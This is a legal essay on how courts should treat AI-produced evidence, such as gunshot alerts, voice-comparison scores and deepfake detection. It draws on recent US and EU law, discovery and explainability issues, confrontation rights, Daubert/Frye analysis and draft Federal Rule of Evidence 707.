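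In *Commonwealth vs. Jose Pena Marin* (2025), a nonbinding decision, the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the suppression of evidence from a frisk that prosecutors had defended partly with a ShotSpotter alert. The same court also rejected a stop based on a 911 caller's report of a masked man waving a gun at noon. According to the prosecutor's *Request for Leave to Obtain Further Review* (Jordan, 2025), the court considered the caller unidentifiable and unreliable, even though she had answered when the dispatcher called back. Courts should probably scrutinize an untested machine at least as closely as this court scrutinized the caller.

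The question in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Juan A. Arias* is whether police may stop a lone person hurrying away from the location of a single alert, a narrower question than the one in *Ford*.

### An accurate alert and the wrong person

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a stop in *State v. Nimmer* (2022), where the officer arrived soon after a ShotSpotter alert and saw only one person. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022), three justices emphasized that the alert had received no special weight, while three others would have required less suspicion for a more serious crime. Requiring less suspicion is risky with automated alerts, because even a false alert reports a serious crime.

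*Commonwealth v. Foster*, the May 2026 Pennsylvania ruling mentioned earlier, also concerned a stop, which requires less evidence than an arrest. Two alerts reported five shots near a house in Pittsburgh at about 2 a.m. An officer arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the second alert and saw Jamar Foster and Tiffany Towns in a parked car. Foster got out and walked toward a house while Towns reached for things in the car, and the officer ordered Foster back.

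Writing for the majority in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*, Dougherty (2026) upheld the stop. He relied on the alerts, the quick arrival of police, the absence of anyone else and the pair's behavior. He rejected the claim that this was a high-crime area, because the officer had said only that it had been a "hot spot" in the past.

Even when an alert correctly reports gunfire, police may stop someone who did not fire. The alerts in *Foster* were apparently correct. According to the criminal complaint, which the court could not consider in judging the stop, Towns told police that she had accidentally fired her own gun. Foster was convicted of drunk driving and driving with a suspended license.

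Dissenting in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*, Donohue (2026) assumed that the shots were real but argued that being near them soon afterward was not enough. She saw nothing evasive in a driver leaving a parked car and walking toward a house. She also pointed out that the setting matters, since a person alone in a field just after a shot very likely fired it, while on a dense residential street the shooter may already be indoors. Her view of the setting is persuasive and would make a useful test for officers as well as judges.

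A hypothetical calculation shows why the link between the gunfire and the person matters so much. Suppose 60% of alerts are real gunfire, and that when police respond to real gunfire and find one person, that person is the shooter 25% of the time. The chance that a person found alone after an alert is the shooter is then 15%. A perfect detection system would raise it only to 25%. Dougherty notes that reasonable suspicion can fall well below 51%, but courts have set no minimum percentage, so these numbers cannot be used to determine whether a stop is lawful.

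### Whether an alert resembles an anonymous tip

An anonymous tip is usually weak grounds for a stop because police cannot judge the tipster's honesty or source of knowledge. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a search based on an anonymous caller's claim that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. The caller had described him correctly, but that did not show the caller knew he had a gun.

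Flaum called an alert "analogous to an anonymous tipster" and treated the 911 calls as the necessary confirmation. The comparison is apt in that the officer on the street usually cannot tell why the system classified a sound as gunfire. But as Rickmon argued, an alert can contain less information than a tip because it describes no person or car.

Prosecutors in *Foster* answered that a tipster may lie out of malice, while the technology has "no human element". They were right about malice, but the technology does have a human element, since an employee reviews the sound before police receive the alert. The better arguments for treating an alert as more reliable than a tip are that the system, unlike a tipster relying on memory, records the sound as it happens, gives a precise time and place, and keeps audio that somebody can check later.

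But these advantages do not show how often alerts are false. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) argues that the company's accuracy claims count missed gunshots but not alerts sent when nobody fired. That criticism is fair of the company's detection guarantee, but its 97% accuracy figure does include false alerts that customers report. The law review article *Bang!* describes a New Year's Eve stop in San Francisco after an alert for two gunshots. Police found a pistol on the man they stopped, but his lawyer later learned that the sensors had recorded fireworks.

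The article also argues that using ShotSpotter is unconstitutional, by analogy with a Supreme Court decision against police roadblocks for general crime control. The analogy is weak because the sensors, unlike a roadblock, don't stop anyone. The constitutional problem arises when an officer treats an alert as grounds to suspect whoever is nearby.

Spurlock's comparison with drug-detection dogs is more useful than either side's comparison with tips. A dog can be wrong but cannot lie, and under *Florida v. Harris* (2013) prosecutors can show its reliability with training and certification records, which the defense may challenge. Police could similarly produce results from tests with live rounds and fireworks, and local records of what officers found after alerts. Dougherty declined to use the anonymous-tip framework and considered all the circumstances together. That approach is workable,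 but a judge still needs some idea of how much weight to give the alert.

### What to require before each step

The table sets out a sensible minimum for each step. It is stricter than current US law in places.

| Step | Role of the AI output | What police should have besides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a patrol car or opening an inquiry | Enough by itself | A record of the output |
| Stopping someone | Reason to suspect a crime or look for a person | Observed facts that link this person to the crime |
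| Searching a home or making an arrest | One part of probable cause | Independent evidence about this person, and error rates for similar conditions |
| Naming a suspect publicly | None | Evidence that would justify an arrest without the output |

The last row is the strictest because police can release a person after a mistaken stop but cannot withdraw a name from the internet.

An officer applying for a warrant should tell the judge how the tool produced the lead. "Voice recognition software identified Hale" is misleading if Hale was one of 51 hits. A fair application would include the size of the database, the number of hits, Hale's rank among them, the error rates and the independent evidence. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant if an officer knowingly or recklessly included a false statement that was necessary to probable cause, and many courts apply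 the same rule to serious omissions.

### Keeping later evidence independent

An AI lead can influence the people who are supposed to check it. The best evidence comes from fingerprint analysis, where examiners have worked with computer-generated lists for decades. In a 2012 experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave 23 examiners lists of candidate prints and secretly varied the position of the true match. Examiners spent less time on prints lower on the list, missed more matches there, and made more false identifications near the top.

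A search of a large database tends to find the innocent people who most resemble the culprit, so examiners who follow up a hit face unusually difficult comparisons. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, for example, an FBI database search returned 20 candidates for a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners concluded that the print was his, and he spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police identified another man.

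The examiner in a voice case should therefore describe the questioned recording and write down a conclusion before learning which man the software identified. Blind grouping, the sorting of unlabeled clips described earlier, can keep the software's result hidden until then.

Witnesses need similar protection. Suppose the victim's father would pick the real caller from a voice lineup 60% of the time and a random innocent man 10% of the time. His choice would have a likelihood ratio of 6. But if the software has selected a man who sounds like the caller, the father might pick him 40% of the time even if he is innocent, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. Much of the father's identification would then repeat the software's finding, even if it feels like strong confirmation.

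UK Home Office guidance from 2003 recommends placing a suspect's voice among eight others. If a database search identified the suspect, some of the eight should be other high-scoring men whom police have ruled out, so that the suspect is not the only one chosen because he sounds like the caller. The officer who runs the lineup should not know which voice is the suspect's.

After a gunshot alert, officers should ask neighbors what they heard before mentioning gunfire or the number of shots. A neighbor who says "two bangs, then a car" without prompting has provided evidence separate from the alert, while one who agrees that there were five gunshots may only be repeating it.

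### Rules on using AI at this stage

Under the EU's AI Act, tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations count as high-risk. The requirements for high-risk tools were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments proposed in November 2025 and agreed in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027. Developers will have to test and document the tools' accuracy, keep technical records, and design the tools so people can oversee them. Police will have to follow the developers' instructions and keep the tools' logs.

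A program that checks a recording for edits or synthetic speech fits this description well. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed police deepfake detectors separately, but the final text dropped that entry, so whether this description covers them is open to some argument. A gunshot detector reports an event instead of evaluating existing evidence, so it may fall outside the category.

Searching a voice database for an unknown speaker probably falls under the Act's separate provisions on remote biometric identification. Police will generally need authorization, within 48 hours at the latest, to use such a system on recordings in a targeted search for a suspect. An exception covers the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime, which could include the search of 10,000 voices. Even then, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal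 effect on someone based only on the system's output.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The California and Utah laws on AI-written police reports require police to disclose the drafting software, but not a voice search or alert that led to a stop. Rules on facial recognition come closer. A Maryland law in force since October 2024 bars police from using a facial recognition result as the only basis for probable cause. In a 2024 settlement over a wrongful arrest, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based only on such a result, or on a photo lineup held directly after one.

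Neither rule covers voices, but a police department could adopt both for voice searches without waiting for a new law. It should also record each search when it happens, including the recording used, the program's version and threshold, the size of the database, every hit, and who saw the results. It should record searches that found nobody too, since those records may help someone police later accuse.

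## What the other side must be able to see and test

A log of a voice search helps a defendant only if his lawyer can obtain and check it. Suppose prosecutors charge Hale with the kidnapping and call an expert to report the likelihood ratio of 100. Hale's lawyer cannot verify that number by listening to the ransom call and the interview. Cross-examination can bring out only what the expert knows, and many experts use software whose workings they have never seen. The lawyer therefore needs the materials used to calculate the number and a way to recalculate it.

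### The disclosure list

Anyone who offers an AI audio result should give the other side the following:

- The original recording in its native format, with its hash and custody record. A converted copy has lost the header and some of the compression traces that could reveal an edit.
- Every intermediate file, such as trimmed clips, filtered versions and draft transcripts. If three seconds of the victim's father's voice remained in the kidnapper's 15-second sample, the defense could hear the mistake in the clip that went into the software, but not in the final report.
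- The software's name, exact version and settings, including any threshold, language setting and reference population. Without these, a second expert who gets a different answer cannot tell whether the first one made a mistake.
- A record of every human edit and every run, including abandoned ones. The defense in *Ahmed* could question the rise from 35 to 158 because the expert had disclosed both results.
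- The validation data, with a score for each test pair and a description of the speakers and conditions. A single error rate does not reveal whether the mistakes cluster among short clips or speakers with one accent.
- Known failures, such as bug reports, failed tests and corrected reports from earlier cases.
- The means to rerun the analysis, ideally a working copy of the same version that accepts the opponent's own recordings.

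The last item is the most valuable because it lets the defense test software that nobody can explain. Hale's expert would first run the same clip through the same version and check whether the ratio is still 100. She could then make changes that should not matter, such as converting the file to another format, which by itself changed Whisper's transcript of the band rehearsal.

Finally, she could compare the ransom call with interviews of 200 other men who have the caller's accent and could not have made the call. If the software is well calibrated, at most about 2 of them should get a ratio of 100 or more. If 9 do, the software is probably overstating the evidence against men like Hale. If the true rate were 1%, 9 or more would reach 100 in fewer than one in 4,000 such tests.

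These checks are possible only while the version of the software that the laboratory used still exists. A company that runs its software online may replace the model several times before a trial, so the laboratory should keep a working copy of that version or have the company preserve one.

### Explanation or validation

Even full disclosure may not explain why a pair of recordings received a high score. The network that turns a voice into an embedding contains millions of numbers set during training, and its developer usually cannot say how they led to that score.

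In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that criminal courts should not use results from AI whose workings people can't follow, and that AI people can follow need not be less accurate. The claim about accuracy is doubtful for voice comparison, because acoustic-phonetic methods are easier to explain but did much worse than automatic systems in several studies.

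A good reason to still want an explanation is that a low average error rate can hide a high one in the case at hand. Suppose a deepfake detector wrongly flags 1% of the genuine recordings in a validation test, and all of those recordings are among the 5% made on phones with heavy noise suppression. Its false alarm rate for those phones is 20%. Someone who knew what the detector was reacting to would think of testing those phones separately.

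The opposing view is that a well-tested system is safer than an untested one, even if only the untested one can be explained. The history of voice identification supports this view. Voiceprint examiners could point to every similarity they relied on, and the expert in *Ahmed* had a reason for raising the ratios. Their explanations were easy to follow but did not show how often their conclusions were wrong.

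The May 2026 note to draft Rule 707, in Furman's report, takes a position between the two. If nobody can explain an AI process, the court should "in most cases" find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. The proponent may overcome this by having an expert show how the machine was trained and by establishing that it has a low error rate, for example through validation studies. The note compares this with the existing duty of witnesses who rely on experience to explain how that experience led to their conclusion.

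The note attributes unexplainable results to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself", a misleading description of these networks. Developers choose the design, the training recordings and the goal, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network's parameters. An expert can describe all those choices even if she cannot explain a particular score.

The note's presumption would initially count against most current voice comparison systems and deepfake detectors, so most disputes would be decided under its exception. That is sensible if judges require a low error rate on recordings like those in the case. The training history also helps the opponent decide what to test. For instance, if the developer used few Scottish voices, Hale's expert would start by testing the system on those.

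### What explanation methods can show

LIME, one of the best-known methods for looking for the reasons behind a score, divides a recording into pieces, such as short stretches of time or bands of frequency. It mutes different combinations of pieces, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each piece a weight. If muting the half-second of silence at the start of a voicemail lowers a detector's "fake" score from 0.86 to 0.30, while muting the speech hardly changes it, the detector is probably relying on the silence. Müller and colleagues found this shortcut in a deepfake dataset.

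Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change at each point in a spectrogram would affect the score, and display the result as a heat map. Probing trains a small classifier on speaker embeddings to predict something such as the type of phone. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings contain that information, although the system may not use it.

These methods can help in choosing what to test next, but none can establish that a score is right. A heat map may highlight one of the kidnapper's vowels without showing how many other men pronounce it the same way.

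An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the model's output, and even a convincing explanation can be unfaithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained numbers in image classifiers with random ones. Some popular explanation methods produced almost the same heat maps afterward, so those maps could not have shown what the classifiers had learned.

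Verena Praher and colleagues tested LIME on sound in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-Agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021). They altered recordings in ways that made a classifier give wrong answers, so they knew which parts were probably responsible. LIME did not reliably find those parts.

Methods for explaining deepfake detectors' decisions have also had mixed results. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus On?* (2025), Petr Grinberg and colleagues compared several of these methods, including on recordings in which only some of the speech was fake. The methods gave different explanations, although one did best overall. Patterns found in a few recordings did not always hold in a large collection.

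An expert who wants to show jurors a heat map should therefore check it first. She can remove the highlighted parts of the recording and see whether the score changes more than when she removes random parts of the same length. This check is imperfect, because a recording with parts removed is unlike the recordings in the training data. But an unchecked heat map could do more harm than good, since jurors may find a picture of a voice as persuasive as courts once found voiceprints.

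### Trade secrets in *Pickett* and *Arrington*

Companies often refuse to disclose how their software works because competitors could copy it. The company in *Rios* would not explain its calculations, but the judge admitted its evidence. The New Jersey Appellate Division took the opposite approach to DNA software in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

Prosecutors in that murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates likelihood ratios for DNA samples too poor or too mixed for ordinary analysis. Their expert at the Frye hearing was Mark Perlin, co-founder of the company that makes the program. After he had testified for two days, but before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the program's source code, the instructions that programmers write. The company first offered to let a defense expert read the code under video surveillance and take only handwritten notes,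 with an automatic $1 million fine for a breach. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years.

The court held that Pickett was entitled to the code, test records, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order to keep them confidential. A defendant must first show a particular need for this material. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how to protect the company's secrets; and any other relevant facts.

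Prosecutors argued that validation studies made access to the code unnecessary. Of the 36 studies, only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. Upturn, an organization that supported the defense, pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the company and prosecutors cited. The court found that none of the studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

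New York City's DNA program, FST, had also gone through validation. When outsiders examined its code, they found an undocumented step that dropped some of the data and, according to the court, made the program overstate the likelihood of guilt. The court's other main example, a competing program called STRmix, is weaker because the judges accepted that testing, not a reading of the code, had first detected its errors. STRmix (2021) also replied that some of the supporting briefs had described its software incorrectly.

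Code review is less informative for a neural network because most of its behavior depends on numbers set during training, which nobody can usefully read. But an error like FST's could occur in the ordinary code around the network, for example if a silence detector discarded whispered speech. The defense should therefore ask for that code as well as a working copy of the network.

An opponent cannot count on getting either. *Pickett* concerns novel DNA software and does not bind courts outside New Jersey. The New Jersey Appellate Division acknowledged that 18 other courts had refused to allow independent review of TrueAllele's code.

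Secrecy causes a different problem when the software belongs to a company outside the case, because no witness may be able to explain how it works. Boston prosecutors wanted to use location data from Victor Arrington's iPhone to place him near a murder. Apple's secret algorithm had combined signals such as GPS and Wi-Fi into a point with a 43-meter circle around it, and the underlying signals were gone. The prosecution's analyst could not explain how the algorithm set the size of the circle or what its "confidence level" meant.

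He had run only 12 experiments, at five places, on a different iPhone model with a different operating system version. Even if all 12 had given correct locations, the true error rate could have been as high as 22%. He also offered photographs from Arrington's phone to confirm another location, but they appeared to have been taken 272 feet outside that location's circle.

Massachusetts's highest court upheld the exclusion of this evidence in *Commonwealth vs. Victor Arrington* (Kafker, 2024), rejecting the argument that reliable inputs make an algorithm's output reliable. The court contrasted the 12 experiments with a Delaware case in which an engineer had spent two years testing Google's location data with 20 phones. Two concurring justices added that a party in a later case may not need an expert from Apple. Secrecy alone therefore did not rule out the evidence, but the prosecution had done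 too little testing to make up for it.

### The right to confront witnesses when a machine speaks

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him, which includes cross-examining them. A statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to provide evidence for a prosecution. Prosecutors generally cannot prove a fact with an absent person's testimonial statement unless that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to question them.

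Courts have often held that a machine's output is not a statement, because no person made it. In *State of North Carolina v. Andre Eugene Lester*, an opinion by Earls (2025), North Carolina's highest court applied that reasoning to automatically generated phone records. The UNC School of Government's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* concludes that an expert may testify to such results without a confrontation problem. But Earls stressed that the data were free of human judgment, and she left open in a footnote whether AI might change the principle. Her reasoning fits a sensor's log of arrival times much better than a voice comparison for which an examiner chose the speech and the reference population.

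The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) concerns the people who do such work. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst, tested suspected drugs and left the laboratory before trial. Prosecutors called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who reviewed her records and gave an "independent opinion" that matched her conclusions. Arizona's courts allowed his testimony on the theory that her records only explained the basis of his opinion.

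The Supreme Court rejected that theory. If an absent analyst's statements support an expert's opinion only when they are true, prosecutors are offering them as true. The Court did not decide whether Rast's statements were testimonial. Under the ruling, substitute experts can still describe how their laboratory normally works, or answer a hypothetical question if prosecutors separately prove the facts it assumes.

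In *Commonwealth vs. Elana Gordon* (Wendlandt, 2025), Massachusetts's highest court applied *Smith* to a substitute analyst who had formally reviewed the absent analyst's work. The court accepted that the testing instrument's printout was not testimonial, but held that the substitute's opinion was inadmissible because it depended on the absent analyst's notes about how she had prepared the sample. The court did not decide whether a substitute could give an opinion based only on the instrument's data.

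Suppose the examiner in Hale's case leaves the laboratory before trial. She wrote in her notes that she removed the father's voice, chose test speakers with the right accent, and ran the software once. If a colleague relies on those notes to report the ratio of 100, Hale has a strong objection under *Smith*, even if the software is not a witness. The laboratory can avoid this problem more easily than in many drug cases, because testing a recording does not use it up. The colleague can redo the analysis from the original file and testify about her own work.

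The right approach is less clear when several people share the work. Sharp (2026), in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, considers the decision well reasoned but writes that it has already created new confrontation problems. In an audio laboratory, one person may copy the phone's data, another may select the speech, and a third may run the comparison. Prosecutors would be safest calling everyone whose judgment could have changed the result, or having the testifying expert repeat their work.

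The purpose of the output also matters. A forensic report that an analyst later prepares at police request is much closer to the notes in *Gordon* than to the automated emergency alert in *Weeden*.

Even a successful objection under *Smith* only lets the defendant question the examiner, who may truthfully answer "I don't know" to every question about the network. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth proposed rules on pretrial disclosure, access and testing for machine evidence, because a machine cannot be cross-examined. The right of confrontation also protects only criminal defendants, so parties in civil cases have to rely on discovery and the rules on reliability.

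### Protective orders, research licenses and independent tests

A protective order lets the other side examine software without making it public. The defense's proposed order in *Pickett* reasonably limited use of the code to that case, barred experts with a commercial interest in competing products, and subjected violators to civil and criminal penalties. It also reasonably let the expert use software tools and copy relevant lines into a report. Restricting experts to handwritten notes and imposing a fixed $1 million fine are unreasonable terms because they make a proper review difficult and would discourage most experts from attempting one.

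The drawback is that each defendant needs an expert, who may have to start over if earlier findings are under seal. Public release avoids this duplication. Outsiders fully audited FST's problems after the news organization ProPublica obtained an order releasing the code.

A research license allows outside scientists to use a program and publish what they find, so one study can help many defendants. The note to draft Rule 707 mentions "meaningfully available research licenses" as something for judges to consider. A license would not be meaningful if the company could limit it to friendly researchers or veto publication. A general study also cannot show that an examiner in a particular case picked the wrong clip.

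Independent testing reveals the least about a company's trade secrets. The company could give a public laboratory a locked copy of its program to run on recordings the company had never seen. The laboratory would then publish the false alarms, misses and Cllr values for each set of conditions. Since nobody needs to see the source code, trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse testing. The laboratory would have to repeat the test after important updates, and might not discover why the program failed.

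In most audio cases, a published independent test and a chance to rerun the analysis would be more useful than access to the source code. Code review becomes important if the reruns produce results nobody can explain, or if the company won't allow reruns. If the company refuses all outside checking, the judge should normally exclude the result, because the party offering it chose a tool that nobody else could test. The same should apply to a defendant who offers AI output to clear himself, since the New Jersey Appellate Division recognized that prosecutors would then have an equal need for access.

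## The admissibility hearing

Once the other side has the recordings, settings and test data, it can ask the judge to keep an AI result from the jury. Suppose a man phones a federal courthouse and says that a bomb will go off at noon. He speaks for 9 of the call's 12 seconds. Prosecutors charge a man named Brandt. They want an examiner to testify that an automatic voice system compared the call with an eight-minute recording of Brandt talking to his bank and gave a likelihood ratio of 80 in favor of Brandt being the caller.

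The laboratory had tested the system on 100 men with the caller's accent. Each man supplied a nine-second clip from a mobile phone and a longer call from another day. The system compared every clip with every longer call, making 100 same-speaker pairs and 9,900 different-speaker pairs. It gave a ratio of 80 or more to 60 of the same-speaker pairs and 40 of the different-speaker pairs.

### The Daubert factors

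Under Daubert, the judge considers whether anyone has tested the technique. For a voice system, that should mean a test on clips like the one in the case. The test on 100 men would satisfy this factor unless the caller had put on a deep voice and all the test speakers had spoken normally. A test on 30-second clips would not satisfy it, because in the call-center validation described earlier, Cllr was about four times as high with 5 seconds of men's speech as with 30.

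A judge should not accept the claim, sometimes made by examiners who report likelihood ratios, that their method has no error rate because they never declare a match. She can ask how often the system gave a ratio of 80 or more to recordings of two different men (40 times in 9,900, or about 0.4%) and how often it gave a lower ratio to two recordings of the same man (40%). A ratio of 80 or more was therefore about 150 times as common for same-speaker pairs (60% ÷ 0.4%), so these results don't suggest that 80 overstates the evidence.

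The defense should still ask which men account for the 40 false results. If three men account for 30 of them, the system does badly with some kinds of voice, possibly including Brandt's. An equal error rate from a vendor's test on celebrity interviews would not satisfy this factor.

Peer review is less informative for software than for most science. Reviewers check a paper's reasoning but seldom run the program, and the paper often describes an older version. A published validation with public test recordings is good evidence if the laboratory used the version tested, but a vendor's white paper is not. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court said that publication is not essential, since some sound methods are too new or too specialized to have appeared in a journal.

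The laboratory can show that standards control the system's operation by producing a written procedure that sets a minimum amount of speech and requires the examiner to choose the test speakers before seeing a score. Suppose the procedure requires 10 seconds of speech and the call has 9, but the laboratory has tested nine-second clips. The judge need not exclude the result solely because the call falls short of the minimum. A procedure that let the examiner try several groups of speakers and pick one after seeing the scores would not show that standards control the system's operation, even if she followed it carefully.

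The evidence on general acceptance is mixed. Automatic systems have become more common, and the 2021 consensus supports them, but most practitioners still use other methods. Under Daubert, a judge can treat this as one mildly unfavorable factor and still admit the result.

For voice software, testing and the error rate deserve most of the weight, because a method that doesn't work can still satisfy the other three factors. Voiceprint examiners, for example, had published articles, written standards and colleagues who accepted the technique.

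### The four parts of Rule 702

The Daubert factors mainly address one of Rule 702's four requirements, reliable principles and methods. Prosecutors must also satisfy the other three. A judge may decide that a low error rate makes up for having few publications, but she must exclude an analysis based on bad data even if the method is good.

| Part of Rule 702 | Would satisfy it | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
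| (a) The expert's knowledge will help the jury | A ratio of 80, with an explanation of what it compares | "Consistent with Brandt's voice", with no indication of how many other voices would fit |
| (b) Sufficient facts or data | Nine seconds of speech that the examiner has checked, and 100 test speakers with the caller's accent | A clip that includes the courthouse operator's voice, or test speakers from the wrong population |
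| (c) Reliable principles and methods | The results for 100 men, from the version used in the case | The vendor's accuracy on clean recordings |
| (d) A reliable application to the case | An opinion that stops at 80, a ratio within the range that the validation produced | "The caller is Brandt", or a ratio that the examiner raised after listening |

On part (a), Brandt might cite the Puerto Rico ruling that excluded a voice expert because jurors could compare the voices themselves. Prosecutors could answer with the experiment by Basu and colleagues, in which none of 169 listeners did as well as the software.

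Part (d) used to require that the expert "has reliably applied" the method, but since the 2023 amendment it has required that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of it. A judge should therefore look at the exact sentence the examiner plans to say in court. An examiner who ran the software correctly but testified that she was "practically certain" would have met the old requirement more easily than the new one.

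When deciding these questions, a judge may consider material the jury could not hear, such as a sworn statement from the person who ran the validation. Furman's committee has proposed adding the "more likely than not" standard to Rule 104(a), which covers preliminary questions of fact generally, so that future amendments need not repeat it. The public can comment until February 15, 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*.

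On these facts, the judge should let the examiner say that the findings are 80 times more probable if Brandt made the call than if another man with his accent did, but not that Brandt made the call.

### Where Frye would give a different answer

Under Frye, the judge asks whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. A year-old system that only two laboratories use could pass under Daubert with the test results above but fail under Frye, because a field usually takes longer to accept a method than a laboratory takes to test it.

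Evidence can also pass Frye but fail Rule 702. Suppose the laboratory used a popular product but never tested it on clips shorter than 30 seconds. A Frye judge might find the general method accepted and let the jury weigh the fact that the call was short. Under Rule 702, the same evidence should fail parts (b) and (d). The difference is smaller in New York, where judges also ask separately whether the laboratory applied the accepted method properly.

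How the judge defines the field could decide the matter for Brandt. Engineers who build speaker recognition systems widely accept speaker embeddings and calibrated scores. But if the field includes everyone who compares voices for courts, Brandt can point out that its members share no single method. A judge who limited the field to these engineers would repeat the mistake of the courts that let voiceprint examiners vouch for voiceprints.

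### A printout without an expert

Suppose instead that prosecutors call a detective rather than the examiner. He ran the program himself, and he testifies that the screen showed a ratio of 80. He knows nothing about how the program works, so cross-examining him about it is pointless.

No federal rule clearly prevents this. Rule 702 covers witnesses who testify as experts, and Rule 701 bars other witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialized knowledge, but the detective can say he is only reporting what the screen showed. The hearsay rule covers only statements by people. In an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the starker example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin thinks the existing rules handle most AI evidence but leave this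 gap, and the title of his article suggests he looks to hearsay law for a solution. Furman's committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software.

Prosecutors might not need the detective to testify, because since December 2017 Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process that "produces an accurate result". The certificate replaces the live witness who would otherwise authenticate the record under Rule 901(b)(9), which uses the same phrase. This is a sensible way to prove that a phone company's computer produced a call log. Under the drafters' note, the opponent may still object that the information is unreliable, but the note does not provide a test of reliability.

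People disagree about how often parties offer AI output without an expert. In testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness reported searching the case law in January 2026 and finding no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions that way. But that search would miss most audio tools, because programs that score voices or classify bangs do not generate content. In *Weeden*, the Pennsylvania case described earlier, a detective introduced a gunshot printout that no forensic engineer had reviewed. Published decisions also leave out cases that end in a plea or in which nobody objected.

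### The August 2025 draft of Rule 707

Draft Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The law firm Proskauer's commentary, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, summarizes the version published in August 2025. That version required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same conclusion. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales.

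Under this draft, the detective's printout would have had to pass the same four tests as the examiner's testimony. The rule would not have applied to a recording of the bomb threat, because a recording contains no conclusion that would need an expert.

The committee had voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. It had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Furman reports that 3 supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

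The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that courts need a rule now because parties already offer AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), an article from a directory of expert witnesses, reports that the New York City Bar argued against relying on the authentication rules because they do not check for hidden errors or bias in an algorithm. Proskauer reports that the group also suggested adding the new duties to the existing discovery rules. Discovery would help Brandt's lawyer prepare, but would not by itself give the judge a test for excluding the printout.

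The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, thought the draft was badly worded. According to Proskauer, it feared that "machine-generated" would cover evidence courts admit every day, such as location data and surveillance footage. In its own comment (American Association for Justice, 2026), it criticized the exemption for simple instruments, pointing out that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples, is not a machine that generates anything and has little in common with a Google Maps result. These are good criticisms of the wording, but weaker arguments against having any rule, because a narrower definition could address them.

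The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favors limited regulation of business, raised a different objection in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026). It praised the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but warned that the rule's text would let in more of it. Furman lists a related criticism, that parties could use the rule to introduce AI evidence without an expert. A party that now hires an expert as a precaution might read the rule as permission to avoid the expense.

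LexVisio reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Those rules do cover Brandt's examiner, but the objection does not address the detective who reads a number off a screen.

Proskauer reports that other commenters worried the rule would favor the richer side by forcing parties to hire expensive technical experts. This concern matters most in civil cases. But if the state offers a voice score against a defendant who cannot afford an expert, requiring the state to prove the score's reliability helps the defendant.

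### The revised draft of May 2026

The committee rewrote the draft in response. The new version covers evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence", offered without an expert, that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. It drops the exemption for simple instruments and spells out the four requirements instead of referring to Rule 702. It also adds several provisions:

- **An expert is normally necessary.** The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may rely on other proof, and the note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.
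- **Notice.** The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice and a fair opportunity to respond.
- **Judicial notice.** The rule does not apply to facts that a court may accept without proof. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, gave the example of distances from Google Maps.
- **A definition of AI.** Borrowing from a 2020 federal statute, the draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set.

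The definition clearly covers Brandt's voice system, but it may be too broad. It does not mention learning from data, so a plain formula that calculates a gunshot's location from arrival times could count as making a prediction. The requirement that the output be equivalent to expert testimony narrows the rule, but judges would still have to decide case by case what qualifies.

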